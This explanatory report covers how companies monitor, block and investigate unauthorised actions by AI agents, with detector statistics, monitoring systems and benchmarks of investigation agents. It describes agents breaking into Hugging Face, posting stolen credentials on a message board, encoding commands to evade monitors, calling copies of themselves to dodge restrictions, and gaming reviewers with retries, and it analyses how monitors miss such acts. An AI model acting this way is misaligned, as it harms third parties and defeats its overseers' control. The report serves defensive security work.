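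The bound also doesn't apply where the detector isn't running. CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* reports METR's estimate that only about 75% to 94% of OpenAI's internal agent traffic from its stronger models was eligible for monitoring. The estimate describes the system in July, before OpenAI finished expanding it. If unauthorised actions were spread evenly across that traffic, and the detector missed 1% of those in the eligible part, it would have missed between 7% and 26% overall. An agent that deliberately sought out the unmonitored part would push the figure higher. Inspectors should therefore place probes at random across all the company's agents, including any that supposedly don't need monitoring.

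### Checking the protection of model weights

The same method applies to the theft of a model's weights, and here inspectors can test against a published standard. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, a US policy research institute, sets out five security levels, each defined by the strongest attacker the system would probably stop.

| Level | Attackers the system should probably stop | Rough budget for one operation |
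|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state-level hackers | up to $10 million |
| SL5 | The same states' top-priority operations | up to $1 billion |

RAND also suggests ways to reach the levels, such as keeping the weights on a few closely monitored systems and letting fewer people read them. An inspector can turn these measures into guarantees to test. For example, it can easily test "No account outside the weights team can read a weight file" with a dummy account and a dummy file.

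A guarantee that limits outgoing data should cover the total across all machines. If a model's weights fill one terabyte and each machine may send out at most 10 gigabytes a day, one machine would need 100 days to leak the whole model, which gives the company time to notice. But twenty machines could do it in five days without any of them breaking the rule. The inspector should test the total limit by sending dummy data from several machines at once to a server that the company owns.

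Passing a test doesn't prove that a company meets the security level it claims, though failing one can disprove the claim. An hourly probe is not comparable to an attack by a state agency with $10 million and a year to spend. A red team with similar resources would provide better evidence, and AI has changed what an attacker can do with those resources. OpenAI's Linux project cost about $1.2 million in model use and produced 948 working attacks, each of which gave an ordinary user full control of a machine. That is roughly $1,280 per attack, close to the budget RAND assigns to amateurs. The comparison is limited because the attacks require an existing account on the machine and the model was unreleased. Even so, inspectors should treat the 2024 budgets as out of date and judge each level by what an attacker could do with current models.

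### Limiting what the tester can do

A good tester is itself a security risk because it holds information about where the valuable assets are and which controls failed, and it is practised at getting past them. An intruder who stole its credentials would gain all of that. The tester can also cause an incident without any intruder. In August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had acted beyond the intended boundaries during tests run by two outside partners. The testing configurations and controls, combined with the models' growing capabilities, caused this.

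The company can reduce the risk by splitting the job between separate programs. The program that reads configurations does not need permission to change them, and OpenAI advises organisations to run read-only scans before they automate any action. The program that runs fixed probes needs only dummy credentials and a short list of targets. An agent that looks for new attacks needs more freedom, so it should work on an isolated copy of the system that contains no real secrets. When it finds a way past the controls, a simple probe can check whether the live system has the same gap.

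Something other than the tester should enforce these limits. OpenAI says Daybreak Red Team works in isolated environments and that a separate "Guardian review" controls which applications and addresses its agents can reach. Companies restrict human testers similarly. When METR and Redwood Research examined OpenAI's monitoring, staff accompanied their researchers on site, and the researchers used company devices that never left the building, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

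Tight limits also weaken the test, because a tester that knows little will miss flaws that a patient attacker would find. OpenAI's October tests dealt with this by giving the agents the source code but only a copy of the infrastructure to attack. The copy has to match the real system closely, or the agents will report flaws that the real system doesn't have and miss some of its actual flaws. Nothing inside the copy should be able to reach the internet either, and the company should check this with fixed probes before it lets the agents in.

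## Detecting unauthorised access while it happens

A red team can't find every route in advance, so the company also has to notice when an agent uses one. The run from the spending example might leave these lines in the log of the agent's tool calls:

```
10:02:11  run-7f31  GET     stats.example.gov/public/2025/claims.csv   403
10:02:40  run-7f31  SEARCH  "stats.example.gov login password"
10:03:05  run-7f31  GET     code.example.com/moss/old-scripts          200
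10:03:31  run-7f31  POST    stats.example.gov/login  account=moss      200
10:03:52  run-7f31  GET     stats.example.gov/restricted/claims.csv    200
```

The unauthorised access begins at 10:03:31, and the agent has the file 21 seconds later. A detector could apply a fixed rule to these lines, measure how much the run differs from earlier runs, or give the transcript to a language model.

### Fixed rules

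A fixed rule takes an event, compares it with a condition that somebody wrote in advance, and returns a match or nothing. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Threat Detection overview* lists dozens of detectors for agents that customers run on Google's platform. Google still labels all of them previews. Fourteen of them work from audit logs or the agents' runtime logs, and the table shows five of those:

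| What the agent does | Records the rule uses | Default severity |
|---|---|---|
| Scans ports | Agent's runtime logs | Low |
| Fetches an account token from the metadata server | Agent's runtime logs | Low |
| Looks up its own account's permissions | Data-access audit logs | Low if the request was authorised, high if not |
| Gets repeated refusals while attempting changes | Admin-activity audit logs | Medium |
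| Copies BigQuery data outside the organisation | BigQuery access logs | High |

A metadata server gives programs the credentials of the machine they run on, and BigQuery is Google's data warehouse.

None of the five would flag the spending run. Google's rule counts repeated refusals of attempted changes in the customer's own cloud, but the agent got only one refusal, for reading a file, from another organisation's server. Another Google detector flags commands that search the container for private keys or passwords, but this agent searched the web. The company could catch the run at 10:03:31 with a rule, taken from the task's written limits, that alerts if run-7f31 presents any credential other than its own.

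Checking a rule takes very little computing power, so a company can apply thousands of them to every event. The main expense is the staff who write the rules and keep them current. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Stefan Axelsson, 2000) reviewed tests for the US defence research agency DARPA in which signature detectors did much worse on previously unseen attacks. Google uses a machine-learning model to catch some of the attacks that rules miss. The model reads the Bash and Python code an agent runs and classifies it as malicious or harmless.

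Port scans get a low severity rating by default, which is reasonable because harmless network tools also scan ports. But a customer who ignores low-rated alerts would have ignored the one that OpenAI received for a port sweep in June 2026, two weeks before its agents broke into Hugging Face. Google's runtime detectors take up to a minute to start, and they store nothing about events they don't report, so customers who want to review those events later need separate logs.

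### Departures from normal behaviour

An anomaly detector takes a summary of the run and figures from earlier runs. It computes how unusual the run is and outputs a score, which the company compares with a threshold. One simple score adds up the rarity of each feature:

score = −Σ log₁₀(p_i)

Here p_i is the share of earlier runs that had feature i. Suppose that among 1,000 earlier spending runs, 300 had a refused request, 5 searched for a password and 2 logged in to an outside site. A new run with all three features, in that order, scores 0.52 + 2.30 + 2.70 = 5.52. If the threshold is 5, the detector raises an alert at the login, even though nobody wrote a rule about logins.

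The sum treats the features as unrelated, which they may not be. If both earlier runs that logged in had searched for a password first, the search and the login together are no rarer than the login alone. A detector that accounted for this would give a score of about 3.2 and raise no alert.

The detector takes little compute, but it needs a history of similar runs, and someone has to work out what a high score means. It also misses behaviour that has become common. Axelsson warns that an attacker can gradually teach such a system to classify illegitimate activity as normal. Training the monitored model can also make unwanted behaviour common, without an attacker. OpenAI found that one of the models behind the Hugging Face breach probed its surroundings more and more often during part of its training. A baseline taken late in that period would have included some of this probing as normal behaviour.

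### A language model as the reader

A language model can work from the transcript itself, together with the written limits and a list of behaviours to look for. For the spending run, its output might be:

```
category   used a credential the task did not supply
severity   high
evidence   10:02:11 refusal, 10:03:05 password found, 10:03:31 login
reason     The limits for T-118 allow only credential run-7f31.
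```

The model can connect the five lines without a rule for that exact sequence, and it gives the investigator a reason to check. It also costs much more. If a company has a million sessions a day and the average transcript has 50,000 tokens, the model has to process 50 billion tokens a day, which costs $50,000 at an assumed price of $1 per million tokens. The model can also misread the transcript, and it will miss whatever the transcript omits, such as the malicious skill's command.

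When the transcript includes the agent's private reasoning, researchers call the method chain-of-thought monitoring. Before using the password, the agent might write that the account belongs to somebody else, which the log alone would not show. OpenAI found that when its models tried to deceive the programs grading them, their reasoning was "highly explicit" about it. The method depends on models continuing to reason in text that people can follow.

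### Sequences and groups

To act on the order of events in the log, a detector has to remember the earlier ones:

```
on refusal   remember the run, the server and the file
on success   same run and server, different credential  ->  alert security
             same run and file, different address       ->  ask the task's owner
forget       when the run ends
```

The refusal in the first line of the log is stored in memory, and the login matches the first condition. The website's archived copy of a refused file would match the second condition, so the owner decides. Google's rule on refusals also combines several events, but an agent that gets in on its second attempt may not be refused often enough to trigger it.

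Chetan Arora told The Indian Express that current monitoring is particularly likely to miss slow, persistent attempts that never look dramatic. A rule that keeps events for only ten minutes will miss an agent that tries once an hour, but keeping them for weeks will connect more unrelated events. If a new run can take over an unfinished task, the detector should also store events under the task number so that the new run doesn't start with a blank history.

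Agents can also spread an action over several steps by writing a script and running it later, or by delegating work to a subagent. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a checker that reviews a coding agent's actions before they run. When the agent runs a script it wrote earlier, the checker evaluates what the script would do. Delegation is harder to check because the main agent's instructions to a subagent appear where a user's message normally would, so a task the user never requested looks authorised. Anthropic therefore runs the checker when the main agent hands over the work and again when the results come back.

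Separate runs can also work together without an official link. On 10 July, one of OpenAI's agents found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the agents' improvised message board, where agents in later evaluations could find them. The next day, agents shared a credential for Hugging Face's production systems in the same way, and a separate evaluation reused it. An inspector who had only the later transcript could have seen the agent using a credential from an internal package server, with no record of how the credential got there.

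The inspector can index the unusual items in each run, such as odd file names, outside addresses and keyed hashes of credentials, and look for items that recur across runs. Comparing every pair of transcripts would be impractical, because the roughly 700 agents that took part in the breach make about 245,000 pairs. The inspector can also count how many runs write to a server that exists only for downloads. OpenAI's staff eventually disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages. The count will still rise if agents reword or encode their notes, which the index would miss because it finds only exact matches.

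A single run by these agents could have justified an alert. Some of the agents took control of the machines they ran on or used strangers' credentials, and OpenAI says its reviewer for coding agents would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it tested. Arora's statement that "individually, none looked suspicious" therefore goes too far, although comparing runs was necessary to find the scale of the operation and the route the credentials took.

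### Why most alerts are false

Even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alerts when real incidents are rare. Axelsson calculated this for a small computer installation with a million log records a day and two intrusions, each affecting ten records. If a detector caught every intrusion and wrongly flagged 1 record in 100,000, about two-thirds of its alerts would be real. At a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be real. He concluded that the false-positive rate limits an intrusion detector's performance more than its ability to recognise intrusions does.

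Precision is the share of alerts that are real:

precision = (incidents × recall) / (incidents × recall + harmless sessions × false-positive rate)

Suppose a company's agents run 1,000,000 sessions a day, 10 of which involve unauthorised access. A detector with 95% recall and a 0.1% false-positive rate would raise an average of 9.5 true alerts and about 1,000 false ones a day, so its precision would be about 0.9%. Perfect recall would add only half a true alert a day. To reach 50% precision with recall still at 95%, the company would have to cut false alerts to 9.5 a day, a false-positive rate of about 1 in 105,000.

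The usual remedy is a second, slower check that looks only at what the first one flagged. Anthropic has published measurements of such a pair. The first stage, a model told to answer yes or no and to err towards blocking, wrongly flagged 8.5% of ordinary actions. The second stage gives the same model the same input but asks it to reason carefully. It cleared about 95% of the false alarms, which lowered the false-positive rate to 0.4%. However, it also cleared about 11% of the dangerous actions that the first stage had caught, which raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17% on a set of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted.

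The table applies those proportions to the company's alerts and assumes that a person needs 20 minutes for each one.

| Detector | True alerts a day | False alerts a day | Precision | Staff hours a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One check, 0.1% false positives | 9.5 | 1,000 | 0.9% | 336 |
| One check, 1 in 105,000 false positives | 9.5 | 9.5 | 50% | 6 |
| The 0.1% check, then a second at Anthropic's proportions | 8.4 | 47 | 15% | 19 |

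The second check cuts the work from about 42 people to two or three, but the company misses roughly one more incident a day. These figures are rough, because Anthropic measured only single actions by its own employees' agents. The sample was also small, at 52 cases, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

A second check could greatly reduce false alarms if its mistakes were unrelated to the first check's. If two such detectors each had 95% recall and a 0.1% false-positive rate, an alert that required both would catch nine of the ten incidents with about one false alarm, a precision of 90%. But mistakes are usually related. An agent dealing with a broken website will have requests refused, try other addresses and log in repeatedly, and each of these can set off a different detector for the same harmless reason. The company should therefore measure a second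 check on the first check's false alarms, where it will probably do worse than on ordinary sessions.

A false-positive rate of 0.1% per action can flag far more harmless sessions than a rate of 0.1% per session. If each session has 50 actions, and each action has an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, about 4.9% of harmless sessions will trigger at least one. The company would then have nearly 49,000 falsely flagged sessions a day instead of 1,000.

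Axelsson also doubted that staff would tolerate even the 50% target. He found no experiments in computer security that tested this, but studies of power stations and other industrial plants suggested that most operators lose faith in an alarm that is wrong half the time. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting before acting on a signal, since responding to every signal is costly and ignoring them all makes the detector useless. Waiting makes sense when a person might be a hacker and their behaviour will become clearer with time. It works poorly for an agent that can log in and take a file within 21 seconds, unless the company restricts the agent's access while it waits.

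### OpenAI's monitoring of its coding agents

Before the July breach, OpenAI published the results of chain-of-thought monitoring on the coding agents its staff use. The monitor was GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of OpenAI's most capable models at the time. It received everything an agent had read and done, including tool calls and chain of thought. People reviewed the more serious cases within 30 minutes.

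Over tens of millions of runs, the monitor raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity and none at the highest level, apart from tests. The misbehaviour it found included agents encoding their commands to get past monitors, calling other copies of themselves to avoid a restriction, and trying to upload files to the public internet. OpenAI said it had found no real case of sabotage or scheming, and that the agents mostly seemed too eager to finish the task.

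The counts limit how high the false alarm rate could be. If "tens of millions" means at least 20 million runs, even 1,000 false alarms at that severity would affect no more than 1 run in 20,000. A large company could manage that many alerts.

The published counts don't show the monitor's recall, the share of real cases it catches. Even if all 1,000 alerts were correct, the monitor could have missed about 50 cases (at 95% recall) or 9,000 (at 10% recall). The lack of alerts in the top category is also only weak evidence that no severe cases occurred. If there had been three, and the monitor had an independent 50% chance of catching each, it would have had a one-in-eight chance of missing them all.

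OpenAI compared the monitor's flags with reports from employees, and the monitor had flagged everything employees reported as well as further cases. This suggests that it catches conspicuous misbehaviour. But employees report only what they notice, and an agent that hid its actions from the monitor would probably have hidden them from its user too. Testing the monitor on planted events would give better evidence, particularly if a red team designed them to evade it.

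The monitor covered 99.9% of internal coding traffic, and most of the rest came from unusual or local set-ups. METR's estimate for July was lower, at 75% to 94%, and appears to include a wider range of agents. The difference mattered because the agents that broke into Hugging Face were running in security evaluations, and OpenAI says its monitoring had focused on coding rather than research work of this kind. In August it said it was extending chain-of-thought monitoring to training and evaluations, aiming to cover every model connected to tools. The expanded system examines sequences of activity as well as single actions, and OpenAI wants it to notify staff within 30 minutes.

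### Blocking before the action

An agent working at the average pace of the Hugging Face breach, two actions a minute, can take 60 actions in those 30 minutes. A company that can't accept this has to check actions before they run.

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, normally works inside a sandbox and asks its user for permission to do anything outside it. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a setting in which a second model answers these requests. The requests cover commands that need elevated permission, blocked network connections, file changes outside the permitted folders and visits to new websites. The reviewer gets a short transcript and the exact request, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It approves or refuses the request and gives a reason. After a refusal, the agent has to find a materially safer way to continue or ask the user.

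*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the workload with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and needed no review. The reviewer, GPT-5.4 Thinking at a low reasoning setting, approved 713 of the remaining 720 and refused 7. The agent found a safer route after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

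In tests on artificial cases, the reviewer refused 90.3% of actions in which an agent overreached and 99.3% of those caused by three kinds of prompt injection. The second figure falls to 90.2% when the test includes deletions and data tampering, though Trębacz and colleagues say that most of the additional misses were not serious. When tested on real requests that users had approved, the reviewer refused only 0.9%. That is almost the same as the refusal rate in the 10,000-action example, so the seven refusals may all have been for actions that a user would have allowed. Those actions could still be unsafe, because users approve many requests without reading them.

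An agent also learns from a refusal that it has to try something else. Auto-review interrupts the agent after three refusals in a row, or after ten among the last 50 reviews. If the reviewer has an independent 90.3% chance of catching each overreaching request, an agent that makes three attempts has a 26% chance of getting at least one through, and an agent that mixes ten attempts with harmless requests has a 64% chance. Real attempts are unlikely to be independent, since the reviewer has the earlier refusals in its transcript, but a single-attempt figure still overstates the protection against a persistent agent. Trębacz and colleagues say that OpenAI watches for agents that try to game the reviewer.

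Auto-review might never examine the login in the spending example. The task allows the agent to use the statistics website, so if the sandbox grants network access by domain, logging in there needs no further approval. The visit to the code page could trigger a review, but reading a public page looks harmless. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that a model that hides its intent can stay inside the sandbox or make a request that looks benign, and that auto-review therefore needs other monitoring alongside it.

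Anthropic's checker for Claude Code, called auto mode, does a similar job with less information.

| System | User's messages | Tool calls | Tool results | Agent's visible remarks | Hidden reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal monitor | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Codex auto-review | yes | relevant ones | relevant ones | yes | no |
| Claude Code auto mode | yes | yes | no | no | no |

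Anthropic removes the agent's remarks from the checker's input so the agent can't persuade the checker to approve an action. It also removes tool results because attackers can plant instructions there. When Anthropic put both back, the checker did worse on overreaching actions. When it removed all three, including the user's messages, the checker missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly requested. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker had identified the danger but accepted weak evidence of consent. For instance, a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) doesn't authorise overwriting the project's history.

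People make poor reviewers too. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked through coding sessions with one clearly dangerous command among the permission requests. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers who had already answered 50 or more requests refused it only about 5% of the time. The testers had less reason to be careful than engineers working on their own projects, but the gap is large enough that routine manual approval is hard to defend as a safeguard.

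Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection. All 720 attempts against each of three Claude models in auto mode failed, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with auto-review. Anthropic is reporting on a competitor here, and OpenAI released a new version of auto-review after the test. The comparison is also weak evidence about the checkers, because only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against the newest Claude models without one. Auto-review made the bigger measured difference, lowering the success rate of attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%.

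BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a stress test with less favourable results, in which auto mode stopped only 27 of 142 actions that exceeded the agent's authority. Auto mode does not check ordinary edits inside a project, but even among the kinds of action it does check, it missed 70%. This account is second-hand, and a Claude model graded the results with human verification. It still suggests that the 17% miss rate may not apply to tasks in which the user's instructions are vague.

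Blocking can have a higher false-positive rate than alerting. When the checker wrongly blocks an action, the agent usually finds another way, so the work is only briefly delayed, whereas a false alert takes up a person's time. Anthropic's 0.4% false-positive rate would be far too high for an alarm that wakes an engineer, since a million checked actions would produce about 4,000 false alarms. But a monitor that only sends alerts can use a slower model without delaying the work, and it can read the whole run, including what the agent did after the suspicious step.

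For the spending agent, the company should block any credential other than run-7f31, because the limit is clear and a program can check it before the login. OpenAI (2026) sets similar fixed limits for its own Codex agents, allowing listed domains, refusing others such as the text-sharing site Pastebin, and requiring approval for unfamiliar ones. An alert is better suited to the archived copy of the refused file. But if the file contains patients' records, an alert arrives too late to keep them private, so the company may reasonably choose to block access despite the interruptions this would cause.

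## Investigating an alert with language-model agents

The alert on the spending run shows only that run-7f31 presented a credential that was not its own. An investigator has to find out whether the login was authorised. A language-model agent can do much of this work because it can run a search, read the result and use it to choose the next search. In tests on recorded attacks, some agents have done this well, but others closed alerts about real attacks after finding very little.

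### One investigation, step by step

The alert includes the run number, the account name (moss) and the server's address. Before searching, the agent lists possible explanations for the alert and a way to check each one.

| Possible explanation | What to check | What the agent finds |
|---|---|---|
| The statistics office lent the company the account | Written limits for task T-118, the company's password store | Neither mentions moss |
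| Someone else was using run-7f31's credential | The address each request came from | Every request came from the run's own machine |
| A web page contained an instruction to log in | Everything the agent had read before it searched for a password | No such instruction |
| The agent went looking for a password | The order of events in the transcript | A refusal, then a search for a password |

Without this list, the agent might assume from the successful login that the account belonged to the company, and then look only for evidence that supports this assumption.

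Next, the agent queries the SIEM:

```
query 1   login events, account = "moss", 10:00 to 10:10      0 records
query 2   tool calls,   run = "run-7f31", 10:00 to 10:10      5 records
```

The first query returns nothing because the company records logins only on its own systems, and this login was on the government's server. An agent that treats the empty result as proof that nothing happened will close the alert. The second query returns the refusal, the search, the code page, the login and the download.

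The agent then checks the identity and the asset. Run-7f31 belongs to Rao's task, while moss is a programmer with no link to the company. The file came from a restricted folder of medical spending data, so it may contain patients' records, which makes the case more urgent.

The agent converts the times in the tool calls, network records and transcript to one time zone, then sorts the entries into a timeline. If the network clock were an hour behind, the file would seem to have left the server before the login, which would wrongly suggest that it had been public all along.

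Finally, the agent closes the alert or passes it on:

```
decision      pass on
finding       run-7f31 logged in as moss and took one file
evidence      tool calls 10:02:11 to 10:03:52; page read at 10:03:05;
              written limits for T-118
not settled   whether Rao had an informal agreement with the office
next step     call Rao
```

Closing the alert should take at least as much evidence, such as a message from the office lending Rao the account. If the agent wrongly passes an alert on, it wastes a person's time, but if it wrongly closes one, nobody may look at it again.

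### How often agents close real attacks

*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, October 2026) introduces ALERT-BENCH, a test of this kind of investigation. It draws on two public datasets. AIT-LDSv2 contains logs recorded during multi-stage attacks, with labels on the attack events, and AIT-ADS provides a method for matching alerts to those events. The researchers replayed four days of logs through a live installation of Wazuh, an open-source SIEM. The agent, which has no access to the labels, starts with a single alert and has to find everything else through four kinds of search and a list of machines.

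The sample had 1,247 alerts, 225 of them from attacks. Tsegai and colleagues compared five common ways of organising an agent, all using GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025. The table gives the results, with some counts calculated from the published rates. F1 combines precision and recall into one score, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), with a maximum of 1.

| Approach | How the agent works | Attacks missed, of 225 | Harmless alerts passed on, of 1,022 | F1 |
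|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | Makes up to three searches, then decides | 91 | 1 | 0.744 |
| ReAct | Chooses each search after reading the last result | 116 | 15 | 0.625 |
| Self-Consistency | Runs three ReAct investigations and takes a majority vote | 122 | 3 | 0.622 |
| Self-Refine | Criticises its own decision and revises it | 115 | 65 | 0.550 |
| Chain-of-Verification | Writes and answers checking questions, then revises | 158 | 69 | 0.371 |

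Direct-Prompt, the simplest of the five approaches, did best, but it still wrongly closed 40% of the attack alerts. Extra computing didn't help. Chain-of-Verification used about 33,000 tokens per alert, compared with about 5,000 for Direct-Prompt, and missed the most attacks. Between them, the five approaches caught 199 of the 225 attacks, so the evidence was usually available.

The agents were more likely to miss an attack when their searches found nothing. ReAct closed 98.6% of attack alerts when none of its searches returned a record, compared with 30.3% when at least one did, and the other approaches showed a similar pattern. Finding nothing hardly changed how often they closed harmless alerts, so the habit looks sensible if judged on those alerts alone. But only 211 of the 602 misses across the five approaches followed investigations that found no records. In nearly two-thirds of the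 misses, the agent had found something and still closed the alert.

Asking the agent to review its own work made its decisions less accurate. Self-Refine changed 95 decisions, correcting 16 errors and turning 79 correct decisions into wrong ones. Chain-of-Verification corrected 25 errors and made 132 correct decisions wrong. In 74 of Self-Refine's 95 changes, the agent had found no new records and had only reinterpreted those it already had.

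The agents also did not consistently put more effort into closing an alert, the riskier decision, than into passing one on. They made roughly as many searches before each decision, and in four of the five approaches, fewer of the searches made before closing an alert returned anything.

### What the repair changed

Tsegai and colleagues then built AIDA (Adversarial Investigation and Dialectical Analysis), which divides the work among four components. The Strategist chooses the searches and writes a conclusion that cites its evidence. The Executor, a program with no language model, runs each search and records whether it found something, found nothing or failed. The Adversary receives the conclusion and the evidence, but not the Strategist's reasoning, and looks for unsupported claims and missing evidence. The Judge then either decides or orders another round of searches. It may close an alert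 only if there is evidence of a harmless cause or the search was complete enough.

One alert concerned a user who had logged in to a mail server seven times in three minutes from an internal address. The Strategist concluded with 95% confidence that this was an attack, because the logins came too fast for a person. The Adversary pointed out that there were no failed logins and no outside addresses, and that a mail program reconnecting would look the same. The Judge correctly closed the alert.

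On the same 1,247 alerts and with the same model, AIDA missed 7 attacks and escalated 12 harmless alerts, for an F1 of 0.958. It took about 13 seconds and cost about 11 cents per alert. A company with a thousand alerts a day would pay about $110 daily, far less than the cost of the staff time those alerts would take.

The Strategist had already identified every attack that AIDA caught, so the argument between the Adversary and the Judge doesn't explain why AIDA missed so few. All 31 times the Judge overruled the Strategist, it correctly stopped a harmless alert from being passed on, and no investigation needed a second round. The Strategist's instructions probably explain much of the low miss rate. They describe closing an alert as the riskier decision, tell the Strategist to try other searches when one returns little, and warn that finding no related events does not make an alert harmless.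 In a smaller test on 300 alerts, the Strategist alone scored 0.917 with about 6,700 tokens per alert, while the full system scored 0.952 with about 37,000. The difference in scores was not statistically significant. A company would do well to improve its agent's instructions before paying to run four components.

The attacks in the main sample were also very uniform. Two Wazuh rules about failed web requests produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. A program that escalated every alert from those two rules and closed the rest would score 0.989, better than AIDA. Writing that program would require knowing the answers in advance, but the sample still mainly tests whether an agent recognises someone scanning a website. AIDA missed all three alerts about scans for network services and one of the two about a user gaining administrator rights, but five alerts are too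 few to support a conclusion.

A second recording had more varied attacks, including password cracking and data theft, and AIDA missed only one of about 20 attack alerts. When investigating the missed alert, the Strategist searched for a web address that appeared only once in a long scan. The search returned only the original alert, and the Adversary and the Judge both accepted the Strategist's conclusion. A separate reviewer can't correct a bad search if it sees only the results of that search.

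### Longer investigations

A full investigation has to establish who got in, how, and what they took, which takes more than the single decision to close an alert or pass it on. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues (2026) tested agents on such investigations with SIABench, a set of 25 incidents and 229 questions published in March 2026 and adapted from training exercises for junior analysts. The agent receives files from an incident, such as a network recording or a copy of a computer's memory, and uses command-line tools to answer the questions. The table shows the average share of questions that the 2025 models answered correctly for each type of task, calculated from the published scores.

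| Task | Incidents | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 | DeepSeek-Reasoner | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer memory | 7 | 79% | 76% | 44% | 24% |
| Malicious software | 6 | 74% | 76% | 53% | 35% |
| Network traffic | 8 | 88% | 88% | 48% | 53% |
| Phishing, logs and other | 4 | 84% | 80% | 55% | 57% |
| All tasks | 25 | 82% | 81% | 49% | 41% |
| Incidents with every answer correct | 25 | 8 | 5 | 1 | 1 |

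Models have improved quickly. The best 2024 model in the test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 71% and fully solved four incidents. Models newer than those in the table would probably do better still. Jajodia and colleagues also tested GPT-5 on 20 questions published after its training data ended. It answered 17 correctly, so memorised solutions are unlikely to explain its score.

An agent that answers 82% of questions correctly can still fail most investigations, because each incident has about nine questions. If errors were independent, the agent would get all nine right only about one time in six. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered every question correctly in one in three incidents because its errors clustered. Later questions often depend on earlier ones, so an agent that fails to extract a malicious document from a network recording can't answer questions about that document. Giving up or running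 out of turns caused 37% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's failures and 23% of GPT-5's. The rest were wrong answers, which are a problem for whoever receives the report because a confident wrong answer looks much like a right one.

Jajodia and colleagues also ran each task three times under identical settings to check whether GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the only models they tested, gave consistent answers. Results varied little overall, but GPT-4o's varied more on the harder tasks. Both models sometimes used different commands for similar questions, and a single wrong command could change the final answer. Both models date from 2024, so the consistency of newer models is still unknown.

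SIABench's alert-triage test produced much higher scores than ALERT-BENCH.

| Model | Attack alerts identified, of 55 | Harmless alerts identified, of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 52 | 80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 54 | 73 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 51 | 68 |

The models were newer than GPT-4.1, but the task was also easier. Each agent received a short network recording containing the traffic behind the alert, so it didn't have to search a SIEM and couldn't miss an attack by searching in the wrong place. GPT-5's perfect score on 80 harmless alerts is consistent with a false-positive rate of up to 3.7%. At that rate, false alarms could outnumber real incidents where those are rare.

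### Fixed procedures and divided work

A company can reduce the risk of a bad search by deciding in advance how agents should investigate each kind of alert. *CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does this. An orchestrator manages the case, and a behaviour-analysis agent matches the alert to a prepared procedure. Evidence agents then query the logs and user records that the procedure calls for, and a reasoning agent combines the results into a verdict. CORTEX escalates the alert if any procedure that applies to it recommends escalation.

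For example, an account might log in from London and then from New York half an hour later. The evidence agent retrieves the recent logins, the reasoning agent works out that nobody could have travelled 5,500 kilometres in that time, and CORTEX passes the alert on.

Wei and colleagues compared CORTEX with a single agent that had the same tools. With CORTEX, the reported false-positive rate fell from 24.9% to 14.2%, and F1 on alerts that needed action rose from 0.66 to 0.78. The median time per alert rose from 45 to 152 seconds, and token use increased nearly sixfold. The accuracy results are encouraging, but the size of the improvement is uncertain. The paper doesn't give the number of alerts in the test set, and four of its seven authors work for Fluency Security, which sells security monitoring. Wei and colleagues also define the false-positive rate unusually, basing it on alerts that the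 system judged to need no action, so the 14.2% isn't comparable with other detectors' rates.

In *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (April 2026), Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov tested a more constrained procedure. One call to a language model chooses up to four prepared database queries, may add one of its own, and picks keywords for a text search. An ordinary program checks and runs the queries and the search. A second call summarises the results, and a third returns a verdict of malicious, benign or uncertain, or requests one more pass. As a baseline, the researchers gave the verdict step only the alert and an overview of the network log.

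The researchers used two half-hour periods from a recorded dataset, one during an attack on a web server and one without an attack. For both, they invented an alert that read only "Suspicious behaviour". Each model ran 100 times on each period.

| Model | Correct during the attack | Correct without an attack | "Uncertain" without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen3 30B | 95% | 85% | 14% |
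| Gemma 3 27B | 81% | 52% | 48% |

None of the models identified the attack in the baseline. The example outputs suggest this was because the baseline didn't search the log containing the clearest sign of the attack, 286 failed logins to one account. The study is therefore good evidence for letting the agent search more logs, but weaker evidence for splitting the work into three calls. GPT-5-mini scored perfectly during the attack but was uncertain about every harmless run, so it would have saved an analyst no work on those runs. Because the study contains only one attack, the 100 repetitions measure how consistently a model handles the same records, not how accurate it is across different attacks.

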